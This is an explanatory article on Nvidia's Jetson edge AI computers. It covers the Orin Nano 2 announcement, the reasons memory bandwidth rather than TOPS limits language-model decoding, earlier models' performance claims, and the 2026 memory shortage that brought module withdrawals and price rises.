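# Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano 2 edge robotics computer

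## What a Jetson module is and what limits its speed

On August 25, 2026, Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, a small computer for running AI models inside robots, drones and cameras. Nvidia expects to ship it in the first half of 2027. It will succeed the Orin Nano Super at the entry level of Jetson, Nvidia's line of such computers, and Nvidia promises "2x the inference performance" of the older machine. Inference means running a trained model. For a language model, it involves two kinds of work that strain different parts of the chip, so the speedup in practice depends largely on what exactly Nvidia doubled.

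### Module, carrier board and developer kit

Nvidia sells Jetsons in two forms, as modules and as developer kits. A module is a bare board that holds the processor and memory. Modules in the Orin Nano family are smaller than a bank card, at 69.6 by 45 millimeters according to *Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026), a post on the Jetson developer site JetsonHacks. A manufacturer plugs the module into a carrier board, which provides the power, ports and camera connections, and builds the pair into a product. A developer kit is a module already mounted on a reference carrier board, for prototyping.

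Nvidia intends the kit for development, not for use inside commercial products. In its *Jetson FAQ*, Nvidia warns that a kit's components may change without notice and that its one-year warranty covers development use only. Modules carry a three-year warranty, and Nvidia commits to keeping them available for at least five years. A hobbyist can start as soon as a kit arrives, but a robot maker also needs a supply of modules, a carrier board that suits its machine, and time to test the two together.

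### Why a robot carries its own computer

Edge AI means running a model on the device that uses its output, such as a robot, instead of sending data to a data center and waiting for a reply. The most obvious reason to do this is to reduce delay. *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) contrasts a request to plan the week's schedule, where a slow answer does no harm, with a command to avoid an obstacle now. A machine in a remote place also has to keep working when its connection fails. Privacy is another reason, and it matters a lot for devices like cleaning robots, which carry cameras through people's homes.

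The fourth reason is cost, though the saving depends partly on how heavily the computer is used. Kubwimana and Huang, who both work at Nvidia, ran a small mathematics model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a much larger module than the Orin Nano. They calculated a cost of $0.302 per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), against $60 per million output tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview, which did slightly worse on the same competition problems. But $0.278 of the $0.302 is for hardware, charged at $0.045 per hour of use. That rate adds up to about $2,000 over five years only if the computer generates text around the clock. If a robot talked for ten minutes a day, the same calculation would give about $40 per million tokens, well above the $4.40 that the paper gives for OpenAI's o4-mini. Running the model locally does save money if the computer is heavily used, or if the robot needs it anyway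 to process camera images.

### TOPS, sparse and dense

The speed of such a computer is usually advertised in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, here on 8-bit integers. AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications between the incoming data and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The graphics processor (GPU) does these multiplications in units called tensor cores. Nvidia lists 32 tensor cores for the Orin Nano Super, running at 1,020 MHz, and a dense figure of 33 TOPS. That figure is consistent with each core performing 1,024 operations per clock tick, since 32 × 1.02 billion × 1,024 is about 33.4 trillion. TOPS is therefore a theoretical peak that one can calculate from the design without running a model.

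Nvidia advertises the same chip at 67 TOPS, which is the sparse figure. Nvidia's tensor cores have had a shortcut called 2:4 sparsity since the Ampere generation of graphics processors, to which Orin belongs. If at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, the core skips the zeros and multiplies up to twice as fast.

Ordinary models don't have their zeros arranged like this, so someone has to delete half of the weights and then usually retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, timed the technique on three newer Nvidia GPUs. As long as a lower precision was available, storing the weights in fewer bits beat adding sparsity on both speed and accuracy. At the lowest precision the hardware supported, sparsity sped up the linear layers, where most of the multiplications happen, by 1.3 to 1.7 times instead of 2. Sparsity also saves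 less than half the memory, because the chip must store the position of every weight it keeps. A sparse model with 8-bit values takes up as much room as a dense one with 5-bit values.

Image models can fare worse. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) reports that a 2:4 version of DeiT-B, an image classifier, ran at 0.8 times the speed of the dense version on an A100, a data-center GPU of the same Ampere generation as Orin, and at half the dense version's speed on the newer H100. None of these tests used an Orin Nano, so they don't show how fast a carefully prepared model could run on one. Qin notes that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running and shrinking language models, dropped 2:4 support in 2026 because few people used it. For a model run as downloaded, the Orin Nano Super's relevant peak is 33 TOPS, and a TOPS figure that isn't labeled dense or sparse is ambiguous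 by a factor of two.

TOPS also depend on the power mode, which sets how many cores are on and caps their clock speeds to keep the module within a set wattage. The Orin Nano Super has modes of 7, 15 and 25 watts, and Nvidia added an uncapped mode in which the module slows down if it exceeds its thermal limit. At the original Orin Nano settings, which stopped at 15 watts, the same 32 tensor cores ran at 625 MHz and reached 40 sparse TOPS instead of 67. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, was 68 gigabytes per second instead of 102. A drone maker who can spare only 15 watts therefore shouldn't plan around the higher figures.

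### Prefill and decode

Memory bandwidth often matters more than TOPS for a language model, though it gets less attention in advertising. The reason is how the model processes a request, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for the whole prompt, so the tensor cores stay busy and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

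In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. It does very little arithmetic with each weight it reads, so its cores spend most of their time waiting for memory.

Kubwimana and Huang compared the time spent reading input (prefill) and writing output (decode) on the AGX Orin. They gave multiple-choice questions to three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models wrote between 2.4 and 7.3 tokens for each token they read, but decode took 192 to 569 times as long as prefill. Writing a token therefore took about 70 to 80 times as long as reading one.

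### The limit on decoding speed

A short calculation gives the maximum speed of decoding for a single user. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, set it out as follows. Suppose a model has *n* weights and each takes up *b* bytes. To produce one token, the chip performs about 2*n* operations (a multiplication and an addition per weight) and reads *n* × *b* bytes. If it can do *P* operations per second and read *B* bytes per second, the arithmetic takes 2*n*/*P* seconds and the reading takes *nb*/*B* seconds. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the token can't be ready before the slower one finishes. In decode that is nearly always the reading, which gives:

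**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

For each token an ordinary model generates, the number of bytes read from memory is about the size of its weights. With a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s, reading the weights of a 5 GB model takes 50 milliseconds, so the model can generate at most 20 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes much less time. If each weight is one byte, the model has 5 billion weights and needs 10 billion operations per token, which a chip with 30 dense TOPS could in principle finish in a third of a millisecond. Doubling the TOPS would speed up the arithmetic but leave the limit at 20 tokens per second.

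With 16-bit weights, decode performs about one operation per byte it reads. Bi and colleagues put the Orin Nano's break-even point at 20.48 operations per byte, above which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. That may be too low, because dividing Nvidia's tensor-core figure of 17 trillion 16-bit operations per second by the memory bandwidth of 102 GB/s gives about 167. Decode is far below both figures, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

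This is an upper limit, and real speeds are normally lower. The chip must also read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and grows with the conversation. Slow cores may also be unable to use all the available bandwidth. When Nvidia raised the GPU clock of the 8 GB Orin NX, another Orin module, by about half and left its memory bandwidth at 102 GB/s, language models generated 34 to 52% more tokens per second, which suggests that bandwidth wasn't the only constraint.

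Nvidia's *Frontier Reasoning Reaches the Edge* covers two ways to get more out of each read from memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for any given token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion weights but activates 3 billion per token, so it reads far fewer bytes per token than its size suggests, though all 30 billion weights still have to fit in memory. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together in one pass. Each pass can then yield more than one token, though the gain depends on how many proposals the main model accepts. Data centers can also serve many users at once and share each read among them, but a robot with one person talking to it mostly can't do this.

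### Quantization

The simplest way to raise the ceiling is to make the weights smaller. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, at some cost in precision. If the 5 GB model above goes from 8 bits per weight to 4, it shrinks to about 2.5 GB and the limit rises from 20 tokens per second to 40, on the same hardware. (It also takes up less memory, which matters a great deal on a module with 8 GB.)

This works even where the chip can't calculate in 4 bits. Kubwimana and Huang note that the Orin's tensor cores don't support 4-bit integers, so the arithmetic used 8-bit integers instead. Their quantized models finished answers roughly 2 to 5 times faster than the 16-bit originals, partly because they wrote fewer tokens. The relative loss of accuracy ranged from 0.62% for the largest model to 6.16% for the middle-sized one, so it is worth checking for each model.

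### Why one performance figure can cover two gains

Quantization helps much less when a task is already limited by how fast the module can do arithmetic. Bi and colleagues found large gains from quantization with short prompts and long answers, but much smaller differences between precisions with long prompts and short answers.

The second kind of task is common in robots. A vision language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, turns each picture into a batch of tokens and processes them during prefill. A model that checks camera images every few seconds to see whether someone has fallen over processes many tokens and generates very few. Models that only detect or classify objects generate no text, and their speed also tends to depend more on arithmetic than decode speed does.

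Very short and very long prompts, however, push prefill back toward the bandwidth limit, according to *SPAD* (2025), a study of hardware for the two phases. Memory bandwidth also limits some image models. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) compares two versions of the final stage of a model that outlines objects in pictures, one of which moves much less data. That version was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the other on a desktop GPU with 448 GB/s of bandwidth, and 2.35 to 4.74 times as fast on an Orin Nano with 68 GB/s. The larger speedup on the Orin Nano is what one would expect if memory traffic was slowing the other version.

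A new chip can therefore improve on the old one in memory speed, compute, or both. Based on the Orin Nano 2's specifications, JetsonHacks attributes the gain in token generation to faster memory and lists the additional graphics cores separately, as a gain in compute.

A new chip can speed up some tasks much more than others. Suppose it doubles the speed of prefill but has only 20% more memory bandwidth. A chatbot that used to spend 1 second on prefill and 5 on decode would take about 4.7 seconds in total, so it would be 1.3 times as fast. A camera system that used to spend 5 seconds on prefill and 1 on decode would take 3.3 seconds, so it would be 1.8 times as fast.

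## From the Jetson Nano to the Orin Nano Super, 2019 to 2025

Nvidia has sold Jetson computers since at least 2014, but the small, cheap models that led to the Orin Nano 2 began with the Jetson Nano, which Nvidia announced on March 18, 2019. It came as a $99 developer kit for makers, students and hobbyists, and as a module for companies that wanted to put image recognition into mass-market products such as home robots and network video recorders, which store security camera footage. Modules cost $129 each in orders of 1,000 or more.

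The Jetson Nano had four Arm processor cores, a 128-core GPU of Nvidia's older Maxwell generation and 4 GB of memory, but no tensor cores. Nvidia advertised 472 billion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The rate for 32-bit numbers was half that, 236 billion (128 cores × 2 operations per clock tick × 921 MHz). That was enough for many image models of the time. In Nvidia's tests, reported in *Jetson Nano Brings AI Computing to Everyone*, the Nano ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on 36 pictures per second, against 1.4 for a Raspberry Pi 3, a popular hobbyist computer. Google's competing Coral board was twice as fast on MobileNet-v2, a compact classifier, but it ran only 3 of the 14 models Nvidia tried.

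In 2020 Nvidia introduced an even cheaper 2 GB kit for $59. It later discontinued that kit, and by March 2023 the price of the 4 GB kit had risen to $149.

### The Orin Nano moves upmarket

Nvidia announced the Jetson Nano's successor, the Jetson Orin Nano, in two versions on September 20, 2022, for sale from January 2023. The company now talked less about hobbyists and more about businesses doing retail analytics and industrial quality control. In a post for developers, it also mentioned smart cameras, handheld devices, service robots and drones. The $499 developer kit followed in March 2023.

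| | Jetson Nano | Orin Nano 4GB | Orin Nano 8GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 4 Arm A57 | 6 Arm A78AE | 6 Arm A78AE |
| GPU cores | 128 (Maxwell) | 512 (Ampere) | 1,024 (Ampere) |
| Tensor cores | none | 16 | 32 |
| Memory | 4 GB, 25.6 GB/s | 4 GB, 34 GB/s | 8 GB, 68 GB/s |
| Power | 5–10 W | 5–10 W | 7–15 W |
| Module at launch | $129 | $199 | $299 |
| Kit at launch | $99 | none | $499 |

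In 2019 the developer kit cost less than the module inside it, but in 2023 it cost $200 more than the module. JetsonHacks, in *Just Super! $249 Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* (2024), explains that Nvidia used to sell kits at a discount to encourage people to design products around the modules, until the pandemic made parts scarce and expensive. Halfacree, reviewing the kit in *Jetson Gets a Rocket Boost* (2023), thought it had gone from a near-impulse purchase to something that only well-funded corporate researchers would buy without hesitation. Teachers could buy the 2023 kit for $399.

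The Orin Nano lacks the Jetson Nano's dedicated video encoder, which could compress four high-definition streams at once. Its processor cores have to do the job instead, and Halfacree put their limit at three streams. Nvidia told Halfacree that it had left the encoder out to bring the Orin design closer to the entry level. Nvidia had suggested the Jetson Nano for products such as video recorders. Anyone moving such a design to the Orin Nano would have lost hardware encoding and needed a new carrier board, since Nvidia lists the two modules as the same size but not pin-compatible.

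### What "80x" compares

Nvidia advertised the Orin Nano as having up to 80 times the AI performance of the Jetson Nano. Halfacree points out that this compares 8-bit arithmetic on the new module with 16-bit arithmetic on the old one. The new module's figure also assumes sparsity. The 80 presumably comes from dividing the new module's 40 trillion operations per second by the old one's 472 billion, which gives about 85.

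The ratio shrinks quickly as the comparison gets more even. It is 42 with the dense figure of 20 trillion, and 21 with 16-bit numbers on both sides (10 trillion for the Orin Nano). It is 5.4 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores. Nvidia's *Develop AI-Powered Robots, Smart Vision Systems, and More* lists the 5.4 next to the 80.

Halfacree still considers it reasonable to compare 8-bit with 16-bit, because support for 8-bit models is a big reason to upgrade. That seems right, since a buyer would run the new module at 8 bits. The sparse figure is harder to defend, because it applies only to specially pruned models.

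Nvidia's own tests gave a much lower number. In 2022 it ran a set of dense vision models and found the Orin Nano 30 times as fast by geometric mean. The Orin Nano wasn't out yet, so Nvidia used the larger AGX Orin kit, set up to imitate it. Nvidia expected better software to raise the gain to about 45 times. When the Orin Nano kit came out six months later, the result was still 30 times, and Nvidia had lowered its forecast to 40.

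Halfacree's review gives speeds for five networks. An action-recognition model went from 32 frames per second to 368, about 12 times as fast, and the person detector PeopleNet went from 2 to 116, 58 times as fast. The geometric mean of the five speedups is about 28, close to the 30 Nvidia claimed. Tom's Hardware also tried to check the claim for its review, *Nvidia's New Orin Nano Developer Kit*, but couldn't get the preview software to work.

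A 30-fold performance gain is a fair summary for the vision models of 2023, but it would be a poor guide to language models. Memory bandwidth limits their decoding speed, and it rose only from 25.6 to 68 GB/s. For a model small enough to fit on both modules, that limit went up by a factor of 2.7.

### A big chip with half its units off

Nvidia built the Orin Nano with the same chip as the AGX Orin, its largest Orin module, rather than designing a smaller one. The full chip has 12 processor cores, 2,048 GPU cores and 17 billion transistors, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Jetson AGX Orin*. The 8 GB Orin Nano uses 6 of the processor cores, 1,024 of the GPU cores and half of the memory connections. The 4 GB version uses a quarter of the GPU. TechPowerUp lists the same graphics processor for both the AGX Orin and the Orin Nano in its graphics chip database, and notes that Nvidia disabled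 part of it in the Orin Nano.

This made the entry-level module expensive to produce. A chip's manufacturing cost depends heavily on its area, and Nvidia pays for the whole chip even if parts of it are unused. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Jetson Orin Nano 2* calls the part that the Orin Nano doesn't use "functionally dark silicon". That part includes separate accelerators for AI models, which the larger Orin modules do use.

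Sharing a chip did save Nvidia money. A chip with a flaw in one half may be unfit for an AGX Orin but still work in an Orin Nano, and Nvidia avoided the cost of developing a second chip. The savings from using flawed chips depended on how many there were. Once they run out, every further Orin Nano uses a chip that could have gone into a module selling for several times as much. Nvidia kept this arrangement until the Orin Nano 2, for which it made a new chip.

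The shared design did help developers, who could start writing software for the Orin Nano months before it shipped by using an AGX Orin kit in the same emulation mode that Nvidia used for its tests. The Orin Nano also has the same pins as the faster Orin NX, so a manufacturer can use the same carrier board design for both.

### The "Super" update of December 2024

In December 2024 Nvidia made the Orin Nano kit faster without touching the hardware. An owner had to install a new version of JetPack, Nvidia's system software for Jetson, and then pick a new power mode from a menu. The mode raised three clock speeds:

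- The GPU went from 635 to 1,020 MHz, or 61% faster. (Nvidia's other specifications put the old clock at 625 MHz.)
- Memory bandwidth went from 68 to 102 GB/s, a rise of 50%.
- The processor cores went from 1.5 to 1.7 GHz, a rise of 13%.

In exchange, the module's power limit rose from 15 to 25 watts. Nvidia renamed the kit the Jetson Orin Nano Super and cut its price from $499 to $249, less than the $299 it had listed for the module alone. Demand soon exceeded supply. JetsonHacks reported back orders at distributors and Amazon prices several times the $249 list price.

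Some customers concluded that Nvidia had been holding the speed back. JetsonHacks disagrees, arguing that early production runs yield few good chips, the software isn't ready to use all their features, and finding safe settings for a device that has to work from the first day takes a lot of simulation and testing. This is JetsonHacks' reasoning, not an account from Nvidia, and it explains why a manufacturer would start with cautious clock speeds but not why the cautious period lasted 20 months.

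Nvidia published speeds for seven language models, measured before and after the update. It stored each weight in 4 bits and ran the models with MLC, open-source software that compiles a language model for a particular chip. Jetson AI Lab, Nvidia's tutorial site, provides the test script, so anyone with a kit can repeat the measurements.

| Model | Before (tokens/s) | After (tokens/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
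| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.21 | 1.28× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 19.14 | 1.37× |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 21.75 | 1.53× |
| Phi 3.5 | 24.7 | 38.1 | 1.54× |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7 | 43.07 | 1.55× |
| SmolLM2 | 41 | 64.5 | 1.57× |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.5 | 34.97 | 1.63× |

The average gain is 1.5 times. Nvidia advertised "up to" 1.7 times, which none of these models reached. The image models in the same announcement came closer, with gains of 1.43 to 1.69 times. One vision language model, InternVL2.5 4B, doubled its speed. The advertised figure matches the rise in sparse TOPS, from 40 to 67.

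### Bandwidth or clock speed?

Five of the seven gains are between 1.53 and 1.63 times, roughly what would be expected if the increases in bandwidth (1.5 times) and GPU clock (1.61 times) both contributed. Bandwidth may account for most of the gain, since in theory it limits decoding. Bi and colleagues also found that long answers were limited by memory on the Orin Nano Super, using models at 16 and 8 bits per weight.

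The 8 GB Orin NX gives some reason to doubt that bandwidth is all that matters, because it got faster when Nvidia raised its clock but not its bandwidth. Nvidia tested the same seven models on it a month later. At its original settings, it had the same 102 GB/s of bandwidth as the Super, but its GPU ran at only 765 MHz, 22% above the original Orin Nano's 625 MHz. If only bandwidth mattered, it should have been about 1.5 times as fast as the original Orin Nano. It was between 1.14 and 1.26 times as fast, which is much closer to the difference in clock speed. The comparison is imperfect because the two modules have different power limits. The Orin NX also has faster processor cores, but those should have widened its lead.

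A likely reason is the 4-bit format. Only the weights are in 4 bits, while the data they multiply keeps a higher precision, so the GPU has to unpack each weight into a wider format first. This adds computation for every byte it reads, which a faster clock speeds up.

The two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, sped up by factors of 1.28 and 1.37, less than the rise in either bandwidth or GPU clock, so something else must have limited them. With its clocks raised in the same way, the Orin NX had the same bandwidth as the Super and a GPU 15% faster. It ran the five smaller models 8 to 12% faster than the Super, but Llama 3.1 8B 21% faster and Gemma 2 9B 45% faster. Both modules have 8 GB, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the gap. The Orin NX can draw up to 40 watts, though, so the largest models probably pushed the Super to its power limit, which slowed it down.

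The power limit rose by 67%, more than the speed of any of the seven models, which matters for robots that run on batteries. If the module draws its full allowance, the energy Llama 3.1 8B uses per token rose from about 1.07 joules to 1.31, so a robot in the new mode would answer faster but generate fewer words per charge. For Gemma 2 2B, energy per token rose by only about 2%. These are estimates from the power limits, as Nvidia didn't publish the module's actual power draw.

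### Production modules and the promise of supply to 2032

The December update was only for the developer kit. In January 2025 Nvidia released JetPack 6.2, which brought the faster modes to the production modules of the Orin Nano and Orin NX series. The 4 GB Orin Nano went from 20 to 34 sparse TOPS, and its memory bandwidth rose from 34 to 51 GB/s. It ran Gemma 2 2B at 18.6 tokens per second instead of 11.4. It was the only one of the four modules without enough memory for most of the models in the test.

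Nvidia now advertised gains of up to 2 times, although its language model results for the 8 GB Orin Nano matched December's apart from rounding. The higher figure fits the best results for image and vision-language models, some of which came from the Orin NX.

The default settings didn't change, so manufacturers had to reinstall the system software with a new configuration file to get the faster modes on products already in use. For the 8 GB Orin Nano, that configuration leaves out the old 7-watt mode. Manufacturers also had to ensure that their products could shed the extra heat. A sealed camera designed for a 15-watt module, for example, may not be able to handle 25 watts. Nvidia recommended that customers create a custom power mode for each product, and it updated its tool for estimating power draw.

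Along with the update, Nvidia extended the product life of Orin through 2032, citing growing demand, so a company that designed a robot around an Orin Nano in 2025 could plan on about seven more years of supply. The extension didn't fix prices, which rose in 2026 because of a shortage of memory chips.

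## Memory shortage, price rises and rival boards, April to July 2026

The CPU and GPU on every Jetson module share memory that Nvidia solders in place, so customers can't buy a module without memory, find cheaper chips themselves or add more later. This became a problem in 2026, when AI data centers bought so much memory that other buyers faced a shortage. Between April and July, Nvidia began to withdraw its older Jetsons, raised prices across the range and offered customers two ways to get by with less memory. Some robot builders started looking at other boards.

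### Why phone memory ran short

Jetsons use LPDDR, a low-power kind of DRAM (working memory) also used in phones. Orin modules use the fifth generation, LPDDR5, and Thor modules use a faster variant, LPDDR5X. Nvidia now puts LPDDR5X in its AI servers, so Jetsons compete with Nvidia's own data-center products for memory. One rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest server system, holds as much memory as 4,500 smartphones, according to a headline that NewMaxx (2026) relayed in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Memory Bill Doubles Grace Blackwell's*. If each phone has 12 GB, that would be enough for 6,750 Orin Nanos.

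Memory makers can also move production from one kind of DRAM to another, so orders for server memory reduce the supply of other kinds. Samsung reportedly raised its DRAM prices by 20% for the third quarter of 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Nvidia reportedly raises GPU bundle prices*. The company expects the market to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory* (2026).

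In May, Nvidia was still presenting the soldered memory as an advantage. Its *What Edge AI Hardware Options Help Reduce BOM Cost* (2026) argues that a company designing its own board has to find memory chips in a tight market and test them with its processor, whereas a Jetson comes with both memory and processor. This is a reasonable argument, especially for a small robot maker that memory suppliers have little reason to favor. But while a Jetson saves the customer the work of finding memory, the customer still has to pay for it. Nvidia's example was the Orin Nano Super kit at $249, and about ten weeks later the kit cost $399.

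### The withdrawal of the LPDDR4 modules

The shortage hit the older LPDDR4 memory first. Samsung has stopped making it, and Wccftech reports that demand remains high even though other companies have taken over some of the production. In the spring, Connect Tech, a Canadian company that builds carrier boards and complete systems around Jetsons, told customers that Nvidia was discontinuing four LPDDR4-based product lines earlier than planned: the TX2 NX, the TX2i, the AGX Xavier and the Xavier NX. Connect Tech's *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116* attributes the decision to supply and prices, and cites Nvidia for both.

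Connect Tech accepted final orders until July 1, 2026, and will make its last shipments on July 15, 2027, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026). Customers could no longer cancel or return new orders, and from July 15, 2026, they could not cancel or return existing orders either. A manufacturer therefore had about two months to estimate how many modules it would need for the rest of its product's life, and had to pay for any it did not need.

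Nvidia had promised longer availability in an earlier edition of its *Jetson Product Lifecycle*, which listed the TX2 NX until February 2028, the TX2i until April 2028 and the industrial version of the AGX Xavier until July 2031. If Connect Tech's schedule applies to everyone, the industrial Xavier will become unavailable four years early.

These dates come from one supplier and may not apply to everyone. CNX Software expected other suppliers to send similar notices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end of life for some Jetson AI processors* reports, citing Connect Tech, that Nvidia had made orders for all TX2 and Xavier models non-cancelable on its side. But Nvidia's price list still included all four product lines three weeks after Connect Tech stopped taking orders.

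Some older Jetson modules are easier to replace than others. The AGX Orin usually fits carrier boards made for the AGX Xavier, according to Nvidia's Jetson FAQ. The Orin Nano and Orin NX are the same size as the Xavier NX and TX2 NX but have different pins, so customers switching from those older modules need a new carrier board. They may also have to retest their software and redesign the cooling, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA is phasing out older Jetson modules as LPDDR4 supply gets tighter*.

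The withdrawals also matter to customers who already use Orin, which Nvidia has promised to supply through 2032. Orin's LPDDR5 memory is still in production, unlike the Xavier's, but manufacturers planning products for the early 2030s now know that Nvidia may end supply earlier than promised.

### The July price rises

On July 21, 2026, the hardware site VideoCardz noticed that Nvidia had raised the price of every Jetson. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the old and new prices of 19 products. These are the Orin and Thor models, with module prices for orders of 1,000 or more:

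| Product | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB module | 4 GB | $199 | $349 | $150 (75%) |
| Orin Nano 8GB module | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | $100 (33%) |
| Orin Nano Super kit | 8 GB | $249 | $399 | $150 (60%) |
| Orin NX 8GB module | 8 GB | $399 | $649 | $250 (63%) |
| Orin NX 16GB module | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | $400 (67%) |
| AGX Orin 32GB module | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | $900 (100%) |
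| AGX Orin 64GB module | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | $1,400 (88%) |
| Thor T4000 module | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | $1,000 (50%) |
| Thor T5000 module | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | $2,000 (67%) |
| AGX Thor kit | 128 GB | $3,499 | $5,499 | $2,000 (57%) |

The table leaves out the AGX Orin kit, the industrial AGX Orin and the older generations. The original Jetson Nano module of 2019 had the largest percentage increase, from $99 to $199.

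Nvidia's pages support these figures. An earlier edition of its Jetson FAQ confirms the old prices for all the Orin modules, and its online store lists the two kits at the new prices (*Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, $399; *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, $5,499). JetsonHacks refers readers to the current FAQ for the new module prices. Eastmoney's *英伟达 Jetson 系列全线涨价 部分型号价格翻倍* (2026) reports that all three current kits were out of stock on Nvidia's US site at the time of the increase.

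Nvidia didn't explain the increase. VideoCardz and Notebookcheck's observers suspected that memory costs were the cause, which is plausible. In February, Nvidia had raised the price of the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer that also has 128 GB of memory, from $3,999 to $4,699. Nvidia's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributed that increase to "worldwide constraints in memory supply".

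The July prices also give the memory explanation some support. Nvidia raised the price of the 64 GB Thor module by $1,000 and the 128 GB module by $2,000, or about $15.60 per gigabyte in both cases. The 64 GB AGX Orin went up by $500 more than the 32 GB version, which is also about $15.60 for each extra gigabyte, and the equivalent figure for the Orin NX is about $19. Nvidia uses round prices, so some of this could be coincidence, but it is roughly what one would expect if the company was passing on the cost of memory.

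Memory prices can't fully explain the increases. At $15.60 per gigabyte, 8 GB comes to $125. The 8 GB Orin Nano went up by only $100, while the 8 GB Orin NX, whose memory runs at the same speed, went up by $250. The 4 GB Orin Nano went up by $150, more than the 8 GB version. Nvidia presumably also considered how much buyers of each module would pay, or which modules it preferred to sell. JetsonHacks notes that the 64 GB AGX Orin now costs the same as the newer 64 GB T4000, and sees little reason to choose the AGX Orin unless an existing design requires it.

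The entry-level module's price rose comparatively little. The Orin Nano Super kit now costs the same as the module alone and is still $100 cheaper than the original Orin Nano kit was in 2023.

Nvidia hasn't said whether the new prices are permanent. They are unlikely to fall soon if memory is the main cause. In October Nvidia raised the price of the Shield TV Pro, a seven-year-old streaming box, by 50%. *7-year-old Nvidia Shield TV Pro gets shocking 50% price hike* (Khullar, 2026) attributes that increase to the same shortage.

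### Thor modules with less memory

In July, Nvidia also announced two cheaper Thor modules, the T3000 and the T2000, due in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, every Thor module comes with at least 64 GB of memory. In its announcement, *NVIDIA Introduces New Jetson Thor Computers to Advance Mainstream Robotics and Edge AI*, Nvidia mentions high memory prices and recommends the T3000 as a way to reduce costs.

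| | Orin Nano Super | T2000 | T3000 | T4000 | T5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Bandwidth | 102 GB/s | 137 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Sparse peak | 67 TOPS (8-bit) | 400 teraflops (4-bit) | 865 teraflops (4-bit) | 1,200 teraflops (4-bit) | 2,070 teraflops (4-bit) |
| Maximum power | 25 W | not announced | about 65 W | 70 W | 130 W |
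| Module price | $399 | not announced | not announced | $2,999 | $4,999 |

The Thor figures come from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules*. Thor's peak speed is in FP4 teraflops (trillions of 4-bit floating-point operations per second), so it isn't directly comparable with Orin's 8-bit figure. Thor's GPU runs about half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, so the T2000 should reach about 200 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second, three times as many as the Orin Nano Super.

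The T2000's memory bandwidth, however, is only 34% higher. A language model that fits on both modules might process a prompt about three times as fast on the T2000, but could generate the answer only about a third faster if bandwidth is the limit. The T2000's greater advantage for language models may be that it can fit larger ones.

Nvidia says the T3000 performs similarly to the T5000 on models that handle text and images, although its peak compute is 42% as high. ServeTheHome attributes this to the two having the same memory bandwidth. That makes sense for long written answers, but Nvidia's claim seems less likely to hold for a robot that processes many images and generates little text, because it spends most of its time processing input (prefill).

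Developers can prepare for the new modules by emulating them on an AGX Thor kit. Nvidia announced software to emulate the T3000 on August 11 and plans to add the T2000 later. The kit costs $5,499, so this won't help anyone on a small budget.

### Software that needs less memory

Nvidia also responded by helping customers fit their software into modules with less memory. At list prices, moving from the 16 GB Orin NX to the 8 GB version saved $200 per robot before the price rises and $350 after them.

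The company had published a guide in April, *Maximizing Memory Efficiency to Run Bigger Models on NVIDIA Jetson*, in which Nvidia goes through the software from the operating system up to the AI model:

- Turning off the graphical desktop, which a robot without a screen doesn't need, frees up to 865 MB. Removing the memory set aside at startup for displays and cameras frees roughly another 100 MB if the robot uses neither.
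- In a program that analyzes video, cutting the steps that draw results on a screen saves up to 258 MB. Rewriting the program from Python in C++ saves up to 84 MB, and running it without a container (a package that bundles a program with everything it needs) up to 70 MB.
- The software that runs the language model can itself take up a lot of room. Heavier frameworks need over 2.7 GB more than llama.cpp, a lean open-source alternative, before they load a single weight.
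- Quantization saves the most. Going from 16 to 4 bits per weight shrinks Qwen3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, by about 10 GB.

Nvidia then released "agent skills", instructions that let an AI agent do much of this work. The agent checks which programs are using memory, suggests and makes changes, and measures the result. Nvidia claims this cuts the job from weeks to days.

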